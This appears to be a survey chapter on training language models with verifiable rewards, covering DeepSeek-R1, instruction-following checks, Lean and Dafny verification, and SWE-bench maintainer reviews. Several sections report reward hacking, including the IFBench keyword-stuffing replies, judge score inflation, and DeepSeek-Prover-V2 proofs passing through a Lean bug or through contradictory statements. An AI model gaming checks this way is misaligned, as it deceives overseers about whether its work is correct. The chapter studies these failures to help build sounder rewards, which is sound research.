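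*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the longer technical report on the same work, states that this training took 198 hours on 512 graphics processors. At $2 per processor-hour, it cost about $202,000, excluding the far larger job of training the base model. The team removed training text that shared ten-word sequences with test problems, but acknowledged that paraphrased problems could have slipped through. Memorization is unlikely to explain all of the results, because R1-Zero scored 88.1% on CNMO 2024, a Chinese olympiad held after the base model's data ended.

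### Mixed languages and the return to learned rewards

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. Neither of its rewards depended on readability. For the next model, R1, the researchers added a third reward, the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language. If the target is English and 90 of 100 words are English, the reward is 0.9.

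The team tested this rule on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. The rule kept the language consistent, whereas language mixing got steadily worse during training without it. The rule hardly changed maths scores but slightly lowered coding scores. The team accepted this because people prefer reasoning they can read.

R1's training alternated imitation with reinforcement learning over four stages. The table compares R1-Zero with the model after each stage. Codeforces is a programming contest site with chess-style ratings, IFEval tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, and AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a language model to judge open-ended answers.

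| Model | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 1,444 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| R1, after imitating a few thousand readable examples | 59.0 | 1,534 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| After training on rule-based rewards | 74.0 | 1,687 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| After imitating reasoning and general writing | 78.1 | 1,746 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| After training on rule-based and learned rewards | 79.8 | 2,029 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

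Rule-based rewards restored most of the maths ability lost in the first imitation stage but did little to improve open-ended answers. For those, Guo and colleagues returned to learned reward models. They trained a helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers that DeepSeek-V3 had compared, and a safety model on 106,000 prompts with replies labelled safe or unsafe.

The rise in AlpacaEval scores from 62.1 to 87.6 in the last stage should be read with some caution, because the helpfulness model was trained on one language model's preferences and AlpacaEval measures another's. Scores on Arena-Hard, which also uses a language model as judge, rose from 75.6 to 92.3, but DeepSeek-V3 had judged the training pairs with a prompt in Arena-Hard's format.

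The learned rewards also caused the problem the team had avoided in maths. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces fell. The researchers therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. They say that a dependable reward is hard to build for tasks such as writing, and that scaling up reinforcement learning on these tasks is an open problem.

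### Tülu 3's checkable instructions

A program can check parts of what a user asked for even when it can't judge the writing as a whole. Suppose the prompt is "Explain how to make tea in at least 40 words, mention the kettle twice and use two paragraphs." A short program can count the words, the paragraphs and the uses of "kettle". IFEval consists of prompts like this. *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) reports that IFEval has 541 prompts with 25 types of instruction, including word counts and required keywords.

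For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues added instructions of the types used in IFEval to ordinary requests to make 14,973 training prompts. They also included about the same number of maths problems with known answers. A reply scored 10 if it passed the check and 0 if it didn't, minus a KL penalty. Replies that reached the length limit before finishing lost 10 points. They trained with PPO, starting from models already trained on examples and preferences.

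| Benchmark | 8B before | 8B after | 70B before | 70B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 84.3 | 87.6 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| MATH | 42.0 | 43.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| IFEval | 81.1 | 82.4 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| Average of all benchmarks | 64.4 | 64.8 | 75.9 | 76.0 |

These gains are much smaller than R1-Zero's, partly because the starting models were already good at the tasks. Some runs of the smaller model scored higher, reaching 89.4 on GSM8K and 84.8 on IFEval, but those models tended to do worse on other benchmarks.

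The examples in *Tulu 3* show that a check on form can require very little of a reply. Asked for the length of a pen in five paragraphs, one model wrote only "Paragraph 1", "Paragraph 2" and so on up to five. *Tulu 3* lists this among replies that are not over-optimised, even though it gives no length. Asked to give the length and use the letter "e" 14 times, the model gave a length and wrote that "e" appears 14 times, but it appears 15 times. When the researchers used a tenth of the KL penalty, some replies had no meaningful content.

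### Unfamiliar instructions in IFBench

High scores on IFEval may reflect practice on its 25 types of instruction. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduces a harder test, IFBench, with 58 new types, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. The instructions are attached to 300 prompts from real, previously unreleased chatbot conversations. People checked that each instruction made sense with its prompt.

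Models with as few as 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval, while leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval's instructions. They are probably right, but they also deliberately chose difficult instructions for IFBench, so the gap between the two scores reflects difficulty as well as overfitting.

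Their training experiments are better evidence. They wrote 29 new instruction types for training, none of them in IFBench, and combined them with those from IFEval. Each prompt contained up to five or six instructions, and the reward was a weighted sum of the checks the response passed. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter Tülu model.

| Reward | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
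| None (starting model) | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Checks only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Checks and a learned reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The model improved by 19 points on types of instruction it had not been trained on. Training on several instructions per prompt worked better than training on one, even though IFBench prompts have at most two. When an instruction contained a number, such as a maximum of 20 sentences, training on a wider range of numbers than the test used worked as well as training on the test's own range, or better. Training on a range that did not overlap with the test's worked less well.

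Pyatkin and colleagues also used the same checks to pair passing replies with failing ones, then trained on the pairs directly, without reinforcement learning. GRPO scored 89.7 on IFEval, against 79.7 for training on pairs, but led by only 30.6 to 29.3 on IFBench, so most of its advantage in this comparison was on familiar instructions.

Training the model to obey the instructions made its answers worse. The clearest sign is the fall in its AlpacaEval score from 33.5 to 21.3, since AlpacaEval's prompts are ordinary requests. In another test, GPT-4.1 rated replies to IFEval and IFBench prompts without seeing the added instructions, and it gave higher ratings to the replies from before training. This test is less fair, because a reply that has to repeat a word five times will look odd to a judge that hasn't seen the instruction.

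One prompt contained a question about how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, along with instructions to include highlighted sections, at least 972 words, and a few unrelated keywords such as "shoulder" and "interview". The trained model wrote the keywords in bold over and over and never mentioned a price. A Qwen base model trained only on checks reached 53.7 on IFBench but 1.1 on AlpacaEval. This training didn't teach it to answer questions, though it didn't destroy an existing skill either, because the model had never had chat training.

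To discourage such replies, Pyatkin and colleagues added a learned reward model that scores how well a reply answers the prompt. With $V$ for the reward from the checks and $S$ for the learned score, the new reward is

$$F=\begin{cases}V+1 & V>0 \text{ and } S>7\\ V-0.5 & V>0 \text{ and } S\le 7\\ V & V\le 0\end{cases}$$

A reply that passes a check worth 1 now scores 2 if it also answers the question well, and 0.5 if it doesn't. As the table shows, this change restored most of the AlpacaEval score but kept only about a quarter of the gain on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues call it a good solution, which seems too favourable. The run was shorter and used half as many replies per prompt, so the combination might do better with more training.

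Tülu 3 had earlier advised against adding a reward model's score, because it made maths training noisier and less effective. The two results are consistent, because matching the final answer covers most of what a user wants from a maths problem, so a second score adds mainly errors. A second score has more to add for an essay, since a word count covers very little of what the user wants.

### Whether RLVR adds ability

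Reinforcement learning can only reinforce replies that the model already produces, as Choshen and colleagues argued about translation. This raises the question of whether RLVR teaches a model to solve new problems or makes it more consistent on problems it could already solve.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. Suppose there are two problems, and training makes a model much better at one while it loses the ability to solve the other.

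| Model | Problem A, per attempt | Problem B, per attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| After training | 0.90 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

With one attempt the trained model is far ahead, but with 256 attempts the original solves both problems and the trained model solves one.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that include images. Trained models solved more problems with one attempt ($k=1$), but their base models overtook them between tens and hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at $k=128$. In one training run, pass@1 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems while pass@256 fell. On AIME 2024, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that a trained model could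 solve.

With so many attempts, a model might guess an answer without solving the problem, so the researchers read the reasoning for the hardest problems that each model had answered correctly. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the counts were five of six and four of six. The results for code followed the same pattern, even though a program that passes its tests is much harder to guess than a math answer.

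They also found, in an analysis of only two problems, that the trained model's solutions were among those the base model was most likely to write. Training on a stronger model's written reasoning, by contrast, improved results at every $k$ they tested.

The study covered models of up to 32 billion parameters and fairly short training runs. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods and suggest that longer training or several rounds of interaction might do more. RLEF gives that suggestion some support, because it still had an advantage at 100 attempts.

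Later work has challenged the conclusion. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a base model had failed in all 256 samples. A noticeable share became solvable during training while other problems stopped being solvable, so a falling total can hide real gains. The base model may already have been able to solve some of the newly solved problems, because a model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 77% chance of failing all 256. A second experiment provides stronger evidence. When the researchers updated the model only on problems with no success in eight samples, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's.

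*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that better use of old skills can produce new ones. Suppose a solution needs ten steps and the model gets each right half the time. It will get all ten right once in 1,024 attempts on average, and has only a 22% chance of succeeding at least once in 256. If training on easier problems raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it will solve the whole problem 35% of the time without having learned any new steps.

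*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 features, or patterns of activity inside a model, that had no measurable link to reasoning early in training and a clear link at the end. The paper takes them as direct evidence that RLVR builds new reasoning behaviour. The evidence is less direct, because a new internal pattern doesn't establish that the model can solve anything it couldn't before.

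The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that most researchers now think RLVR's effect depends on the problem. RLVR sharpens the model's choice among solutions when the base model already succeeds, and may produce new behaviour on problems at the edge of its ability. GRPO's arithmetic supports this view, because the model learns a lot from a group of answers with one success in 16 but nothing from a group with none. Yue and colleagues' finding still describes what ordinary training does to small models, but it matters less to a user who asks once and reads one answer, because pass@1 measures that user's experience.

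### Gains from random rewards

If RLVR mostly brings out existing ability, the reward might not need to be correct. Shao and colleagues tested this in 2025 by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model from Alibaba, on random rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. On AIME 2025, which was newer than the model, the gains from random rewards largely vanished.

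A random reward is unrelated to the reply, so the ordinary policy gradient should average to zero. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping. With a clipping limit of 0.2, a token with probability 0.9 can fall only to 0.72, but its upper limit is 1.08, which no probability can reach. A token with probability 0.1 has reachable limits on both sides, at 0.08 and 0.12. Clipping therefore blocks some of the updates that would make likely tokens less likely, but none that would make them more likely. Over many random updates, this strengthens the model's existing tendencies. One of this Qwen model's tendencies was to reason in a style resembling computer code, which helped on these problems.

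Another group of researchers suspected contamination, meaning that the model had seen the test problems before. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases. Llama 3.1 8B did so in 3.8%. On a new benchmark that the model couldn't have memorised, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Their explanation is that training with random rewards helped the model recall answers it already had.

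In *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), a third group disputes both explanations. It calculates that the bias from clipping is too small to carry a useful signal, and describes random-reward training with clipping as mainly changing how varied the model's output is. It also reports gains on models outside the Qwen family, which it attributes to the strength of the starting model. The group believes that its training problems don't overlap with Qwen's, and notes that Qwen's developers acknowledged possible contamination because the training and test parts of MATH are so similar.

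When the reward is random, even the content of the prompts matters. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model on meaningless strings of tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a maths problem came before the string, and Qwen and Llama models showed the same pattern. The instruction can evoke useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce.

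These accounts are partly compatible. Random updates may strengthen whatever a model tends to do, and the effect on a test depends on whether that tendency is a good method, a memorised answer or a bad habit. Contamination best explains the size of the gain on MATH-500 and why it nearly disappears on AIME 2025, but it can't explain gains in models that hadn't seen the problems.

Contamination also affects the pass@k dispute. Yue and colleagues relied heavily on Qwen models and used MATH-500, so the base models may have recalled some of their correct answers at large $k$. Their main result doesn't depend on this, because it also held for a Llama model and for programming problems from August 2024 to January 2025. Anyone testing a new reward therefore needs a second model family and test problems newer than the model, in addition to a comparison run with an uninformative reward.

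### Rubrics and model judges

A letter of complaint has no correct final answer, and its word count is a poor measure of its quality. A developer can instead write a rubric, a list of criteria with points, and have a language model judge each reply against it. The rubric might give four points for explaining what went wrong, four for stating what the customer wants and two for fitting on one page. A half-page letter that explains the fault but doesn't state what the customer wants would score six out of ten. A program can check the length, but the other two criteria need the language model's judgment.

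With a rubric, the judge answers narrower questions than it would for a single overall rating, and it is easier to see where a score came from. The judge can still answer those questions wrongly, and training will reinforce any reply that benefits from the mistake. *CLARity* (2025) gives an example from its method for training models on expert questions, which normally adds a language model's score only after a first stage of training. When the researchers used that score from the start, replies became much shorter and their quality fell. The researchers think the model had learned to keep its reasoning simple, even on questions that needed more, because the judge gave simple reasoning higher scores. Another language model measured the loss of quality, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would also have found the replies worse.

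Pan, He and colleagues (2024) compared a model judge with human raters in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. They had GPT-3.5 revise 23 personal essays from college applications five times each. A second copy of GPT-3.5 scored every version and suggested changes. The rubric covered grammar and punctuation, depth, detail and style, each scored from 1 to 10, with sample essays to show what the scores meant. Three people with a background in the humanities also rated each version using the same rubric, without seeing the others.

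The judge and the people gave the original essays similar scores. As the revisions continued, the judge's overall scores rose well above the human ones, which fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation, the criterion closest to a fixed rule. The overall scores diverged through feedback in the conversation alone, without any training.

Most of the inflation came from letting the judge see earlier drafts and comments. When GPT-3.5 scored each essay without them, its scores stayed close to the human ones. The gap was also statistically insignificant when the writer and the judge saw different amounts of this history. With GPT-4 in both roles, the judge's scores were still too high, but human scores rose in the later rounds instead of falling. Pan and colleagues take this as a sign that stronger models may be less prone to the problem, though two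 models are too few to establish a trend.

TranslateGemma's 2026 results suggest the same kind of inflation, since its learned score improved much more than the professional translators' ratings did. When experts disagree as much as the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study, a judge that closely matched one of them would often contradict the others.

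## Proof checkers in AlphaProof and verified programming

A proof assistant checks the reasoning, unlike the answer check that rewarded R1-Zero in maths. The user writes a statement and a proof in a formal language, and the software accepts the proof only if every step follows from an axiom, a rule of logic or a theorem it has already checked. AlphaProof and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, the two theorem-proving systems described here, both use a proof assistant called Lean.

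### How Lean checks a proof

This line contains a small theorem and a failed attempt to prove it:

```
theorem add_swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm b a
```

The part before `:=` is the statement to prove, that a + b = b + a for any natural numbers a and b. The part after it is the proof, which applies `Nat.add_comm`, a library theorem that takes two numbers x and y and gives x + y = y + x. The proof lists the two numbers in the wrong order, so its type is `b + a = a + b` instead of `a + b = b + a`, and Lean rejects the line with a "type mismatch" error. Lean accepts the proof if it ends in `Nat.add_comm a b`.

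Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type, so checking a proof is the same kind of work as checking that a C++ variable holds a string. Users seldom write out every step. Instead they call tactics, which are programs that search for a proof and write it out in full. Tactics are large and can have bugs, but a much smaller program, the kernel, checks the finished proof. *What is the kernel?* explains that this design lets people verify a proof without trusting the code that found it.

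The accepted proof covers every pair of numbers, while a test suite can try only some of them. Barring bugs in the checker, an accepted proof proves the statement as written, so this is the strictest of the computed signals. The method also works for very long arguments. The theorems with fully checked proofs include the four-colour theorem, the Kepler conjecture and Fermat's Last Theorem, as Hales notes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026).

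As a reward, though, the kernel's verdict is very sparse. A proof with one missing step fails just as a page of nonsense does.

### AlphaProof's training loop

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) introduced AlphaProof, and the company published the full method in *Nature* in November 2025. AlphaProof combines a language model with AlphaZero, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that had earlier taught itself chess, shogi and Go. Few people write formal mathematics, so the system needed a way to make its own practice problems. Its training works as follows:

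1. A version of Google's Gemini model, trained for this task, translates about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean statements.
2. AlphaProof searches over possible proof steps for each statement, looking for either a proof or a disproof.
3. The language model learns from every proof that Lean verifies, which helps it solve harder problems in the next round.
4. If a problem remains unsolved, AlphaProof generates variations of it and learns from the ones it can prove, until it finds a full solution to the original.

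Looking for disproofs makes translation errors less harmful during training. If Gemini leaves out a condition and the statement becomes false, no proof exists, but a disproof is still correct mathematics that the model can learn from.

The variations deal with sparse rewards, because a model that can't yet prove the original statement may be able to prove a related one. For example, an easier variation of a claim about all whole numbers might cover only the even ones.

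Google DeepMind tested AlphaProof on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a six-problem contest for top school students. It solved three problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, one point below the gold-medal threshold. People had translated the problems into formal language for the systems. The systems took up to three days on some problems, whereas contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

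By late 2026, AI systems were proving new theorems in large numbers. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers of new results, and its models had worked for an average of three hours on each, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). About 45% came with some Lean code, as Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports. Three papers, none with Lean code, were later retracted because of a sign error. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used AI to help prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The communities that maintain Lean and its main library declared full confidence in the proof after computer checks, according to News Made Clear's *Lean community backs Anthropic mathematician's Riemann hypothesis proof* (2026).

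### Splitting a proof into subgoals

*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes an open system that makes hard problems easier by breaking the proof into pieces, whereas AlphaProof trained on variations of the whole problem.

DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model, first plans the proof in ordinary language and writes a Lean outline. In an outline for proving that n(n + 1) is always even, the first claim might be that either n or n + 1 is even, and the second that a product with an even factor is even. Each claim ends in `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. A smaller model with 7 billion parameters then tries to prove the claims one at a time, and it may use earlier claims as assumptions. If it proves them all, the outline and these proofs together form a complete proof.

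Suppose a proof needs four such claims, and the small model proves each one in 20% of attempts. It will prove all four in 0.16% of attempts at the whole proof, so 128 attempts have an 18.5% chance of at least one success. If it instead makes 32 attempts at each claim separately, for the same total of 128, it has a 99.7% chance of proving all four. This works only if the outline is sound, since no number of attempts will prove a false claim.

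Ren and colleagues used the individual claims as extra practice problems, easier than the originals. They paired each assembled proof with DeepSeek-V3's plan, which gave them a few hundred worked examples for training a model with 671 billion parameters. They then trained that model with GRPO. It wrote 32 proofs for each problem and received a reward of 1 for each proof that Lean accepted and 0 otherwise. The researchers chose hard problems that the model could sometimes solve, and early in training they also penalised proofs that left out claims from the plan.

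They tested the model on miniF2F, a set of formalised competition problems, with and without written reasoning before the proof.

| Attempts per problem | Solved without reasoning | Solved with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.5% | 61.9% |
| 32 | 73.8% | 82.4% |
| 1,024 | 76.7% | 86.6% |
| 8,192 | 78.3% | 88.9% |

Replies with reasoning were about nine times as long, but the extra length doesn't explain why they did better. Thirty-two attempts with reasoning solved more problems than 1,024 without it, and used less text in total. However, the training for the two modes also differed, and the paper has no comparison with a model trained without subgoals. The results show that the full method works, but not how much the subgoals contribute.

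### Bugs in the checker

On PutnamBench, a harder set of university competition problems, the large model solved 49 of 658. The 7-billion-parameter version solved 13 that the large one had missed, often by using functions for the sizes of finite sets. Ren and colleagues described this apparent discovery as a skill that the model had found through reinforcement learning.

Lean users soon found that some of these proofs had passed only because of a bug in Lean. According to Rute's *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* (2025), they contained a command that leaves a gap in the proof, which Lean should have reported. In the old version of Lean that the team used, a bug outside the kernel suppressed the warning when the proof also contained a certain kind of step. The theorem then never reached the kernel, and the team's software seems to have treated the absence of an error as success. At least three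 proofs relied on the bug, including two of the small model's PutnamBench solutions. Rute found the set-size functions especially suspicious because they can trigger it.

The kernel protects a training run only if the run confirms that the kernel checked the proof. A standard command that lists a theorem's axioms would have exposed these cases, because Lean would have reported an error saying that the theorem didn't exist.

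The kernel can also be wrong. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. According to the developers' account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan then reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows, and the developers released a fix for the kernel within an hour of that report.

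The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* advises treating unreviewed AI-written proofs as possibly designed to deceive. For high-risk cases, it recommends writing the statement in a separate trusted file, building the proof in isolation and checking it with a second, independently written program as well as the kernel. The second checker didn't have the July bug, but The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) reports that Kumar showed one proof could exploit both that bug and a different one in the second checker. Developers have fixed both. Such bugs are rare, and people can recheck old proofs after a fix, but a model in training may produce millions of attempts and needs to find a bug only once to start earning rewards from it.

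### Errors in the formal statement

A perfect checker would still accept a proof of the wrong statement. Formal languages have conventions that are easy to overlook. In Lean, for example, dividing one natural number by another discards the remainder, so 1/4 is 0. Suppose a problem begins "the fourth root of x is 2", and someone writes this as x to the power 1/4 equals 2. If Lean treats 1 and 4 as natural numbers, the exponent is 0, and the assumption becomes 1 = 2. Any answer to the problem, right or wrong, can then be proved.

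Provers have exploited such mistakes. In a Zulip Chat Archive (2025) discussion, a participant found that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had "solved" a miniF2F problem with a faulty formal statement by deriving a contradiction, and suggested that the model may have learned during training to look for such errors. Rute also listed errors in ProverBench, the problem set that the DeepSeek team released with the model. Some statements were false and therefore unprovable, while others had contradictory assumptions, from which any conclusion follows.

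The first kind of error wastes attempts. The second is worse for training, because the model earns full reward for ignoring the mathematics.

In *ProofGate*, Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu rechecked 438 of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's published miniF2F proofs, and all of them passed the kernel. But when they used a language model to compare the formal statements with the original problems, it flagged 15.2% of those in the test half as mismatched. The proofs of those statements, though valid, may prove something other than the intended problem. The model's comparisons can also be wrong, but the 15.2% figure was within 1.2 percentage points of a rate based on expert judgments.

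### Specifications that allow too much

In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the programmer writes a specification of what a piece of code does, and the verifier tries to prove that the code meets it for every permitted input. The same problem arises here because a specification can be true of the code but describe very little of what it does.

*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with `Max`, a short program that returns the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty. One possible specification requires the result to be at least as large as every number in the list. The program meets this requirement, so the specification verifies, but the specification would also allow a result of 100 for the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5. When Dafny checks code that calls `Max`, it relies only on the specification. It therefore can't verify a caller that needs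 the result to be a number from the list, even though `Max` returns one whenever the list isn't empty.

Huang and colleagues trained models to write specifications for finished programs, along with the hints the verifier needs to check loops. If the reward had depended only on passing the verifier, a specification that allows every result would have earned as much as an exact one. They therefore prepared a set of wrong results for each program in advance. A language model proposed inputs, the researchers ran the program on them to get the true outputs, and the language model then replaced each output with plausible wrong ones. These programs always give the same output for the same input, so any changed output is wrong.

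The reward has four parts. A model earns 0.05 for a readable answer, 0.15 if the annotated program compiles, 0.30 if it verifies, and up to 0.50 for the share of wrong results that its specification rejects. It can earn each part only after earning the previous one. The table applies this reward to `Max`, with three wrong results for the list above and one for an empty list.

| Specification | 14 | 100 | 3 | 99 for an empty list | Total reward |
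|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For non-empty lists, at least as large as every number | allowed | allowed | rejected | allowed | 0.625 |
| Also one of the numbers in the list | rejected | rejected | rejected | allowed | 0.875 |
| Also −1 for an empty list | rejected | rejected | rejected | rejected | 1.0 |

The model gets no reward for cheating by changing the program, telling the verifier to assume a claim without proof, or writing an empty specification, such as one that every result satisfies. Huang and colleagues added the rule against empty specifications because one that verifies would otherwise score higher than a serious attempt that doesn't.

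They trained on 4,389 programs and tested on 232 longer ones from programming contests. ReForm, an earlier method, gives a yes-or-no reward based on whether a specification is at least as strong as the dataset's reference specification. The first three models below have 7 billion parameters. All the models had eight attempts per program.

| Model | Programs verified | Wrong results rejected | At least as strong as the reference |
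|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 11.2% | 21.4% | 6.5% |
| ReForm's reward | 14.2% | 20.0% | 7.8% |
| SpecRL | 16.8% | 27.0% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 22.8% | 26.3% | not reported |

The paper's abstract reports a 49.96% relative improvement in verification over imitation. SpecRL verified 39 of the 232 programs, while the imitation model verified 26. That is useful progress for a small model, but more than four fifths of the programs still failed verification.

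The second column also needs careful reading, because its average evidently includes specifications that failed verification. SpecRL's models rejected 27.0% of wrong results but verified only 16.8% of programs. A specification that fails verification can reject wrong results simply by being false. If it required the result of `Max` always to be 7, it would reject all four wrong results in the example and the correct ones as well. When Huang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model without the verification reward, it rejected 29.4% of wrong results with one attempt, up from 22.2% with the reward, but it verified fewer programs than the imitation model. The last column is better evidence of useful specifications, because Dafny has to prove the comparison. SpecRL leads ReForm by three programs in that column.

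One example, a program that searches a list for a name and returns true or false, shows what a graded reward can add. The reference specification requires a match to exist if the answer is true, but it allows the program to answer false whatever the list contains, and it rejected two of eight wrong results. The model trained with ReForm's reward wrote a specification that also requires the answer to be true when the first entry matches. That was enough to beat the reference and earn full reward, though the specification still rejected only five of the wrong results. SpecRL's model wrote a specification that requires the answer to be true exactly when there is a match anywhere in the list, and it rejected all eight.

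Preparing the wrong results for all the programs cost about $250, far less than having people judge specifications one by one. But each program has only about 12 of these results on average, so a specification that rejects them all may still allow other wrong results, just as incorrect code can pass an incomplete test suite.

SpecRL also takes the program itself as the standard of correctness. If `Max` had a bug and returned the smallest number, an exact specification would require the smallest number, pass the verifier, and receive full reward. A person reading that specification could see at once that it contradicts the program's name, whereas a specification loose enough to fit both the correct and buggy versions would hide the bug.

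## How passing tests compares with maintainers' judgment on SWE-bench

Most software projects have no formal specification, so their developers rely on tests and on a colleague who reviews each proposed change before it is merged. SWE-bench, a benchmark for coding agents, uses tests from such projects but involves no reviewer. Researchers have since had maintainers review agents' changes, which is the most direct way to find out how well test results can replace human judgment.

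### How SWE-bench grades a change

Open-source projects collect bug reports and feature requests, called issues, on sites such as GitHub. A developer who wants to resolve an issue submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes to the code and usually to the tests. A maintainer, someone responsible for the project, then either asks for improvements or merges the request into the main version of the code.

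SWE-bench dates from 2023 and contains 2,294 issues that developers had already resolved in 12 Python projects. Grading works as follows:

1. The model gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix. It doesn't see the tests.
2. It writes a patch, a set of edits to the code.
3. The system applies the patch, adds the test files from the developer's own pull request and runs them.
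4. The patch counts as correct only if every test passes. At least one test fails on the unfixed code, so it checks the fix. Others usually pass both before and after the fix, and show whether the patch broke something else.

In 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench problems, with three engineers on each, to remove those with vague descriptions or tests that would reject a correct fix. It kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

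The developers wrote the tests to check one particular fix and had no reason to prepare for every wrong fix that someone else might try. SWE-bench also runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran all the projects' test files on patches that had passed. On average, 7.8% of these patches failed, which lowered the scores of the three tools in the study by 4.5 percentage points.

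### METR's reviews of passing changes

In a small first comparison by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large projects (*Research Update*, 2025). The issues had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the developers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff then read one attempt for each of 15 issues and judged that none was ready to merge.

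Only four of those 15 attempts had passed the tests, which is too few to conclude much about passing changes in general. One of the four got the main function wrong. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had missing or substandard documentation. In one case, the agent wrote a working function to cut a piece out of a string without splitting an emoji, but the code was longer than necessary and didn't use a helper function the project already had. METR estimated that the four would take 26 minutes each to fix, about a third of the time the original developers had needed for an average issue.

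The larger study is METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). METR recruited four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest). They reviewed 296 changes by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, covering 95 issues. The reviews took place on GitHub, in a private copy of each project restored to its state at the time of the issue. METR didn't tell the maintainers who had written each change. They accepted each change or requested improvements, and gave their main reason. METR asked them to overlook missing tests because it hadn't prompted the agents to write proper ones.

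The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human-written changes. They accepted only 68%, although the projects had merged all of them. They rated about 85% of the 47 changes as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. Many of the rejections must therefore have concerned final details on which reviewers differ.

To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, if a model passes the tests on 60% of issues and maintainers accept its changes on 24%, the adjusted acceptance rate is 24/0.68, or about 35%, which is 25 points below the pass rate. The actual gap averaged 24 points across the five models. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing changes even after the adjustment.

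The adjustment is based on only 47 human changes, so the 68% is uncertain by about 13 points either way, and METR's error estimates don't include this uncertainty. In the example, the gap would be 16 points if the true rate were 55% and 30 points if it were 81%. The gap is therefore real, but its size is approximate. It also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

Maintainers gave three kinds of reasons for refusing a change that passed the tests. Some changes didn't resolve the issue, some resolved it but broke other code, and others worked but were poor code, for example because they were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Tests could in principle catch the first two problems, but not poor code that behaves correctly. Newer Claude models moved from failing the tests to failing only on quality, and then improved on quality too. GPT-5 was clearly weaker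 on quality than the Claude models.

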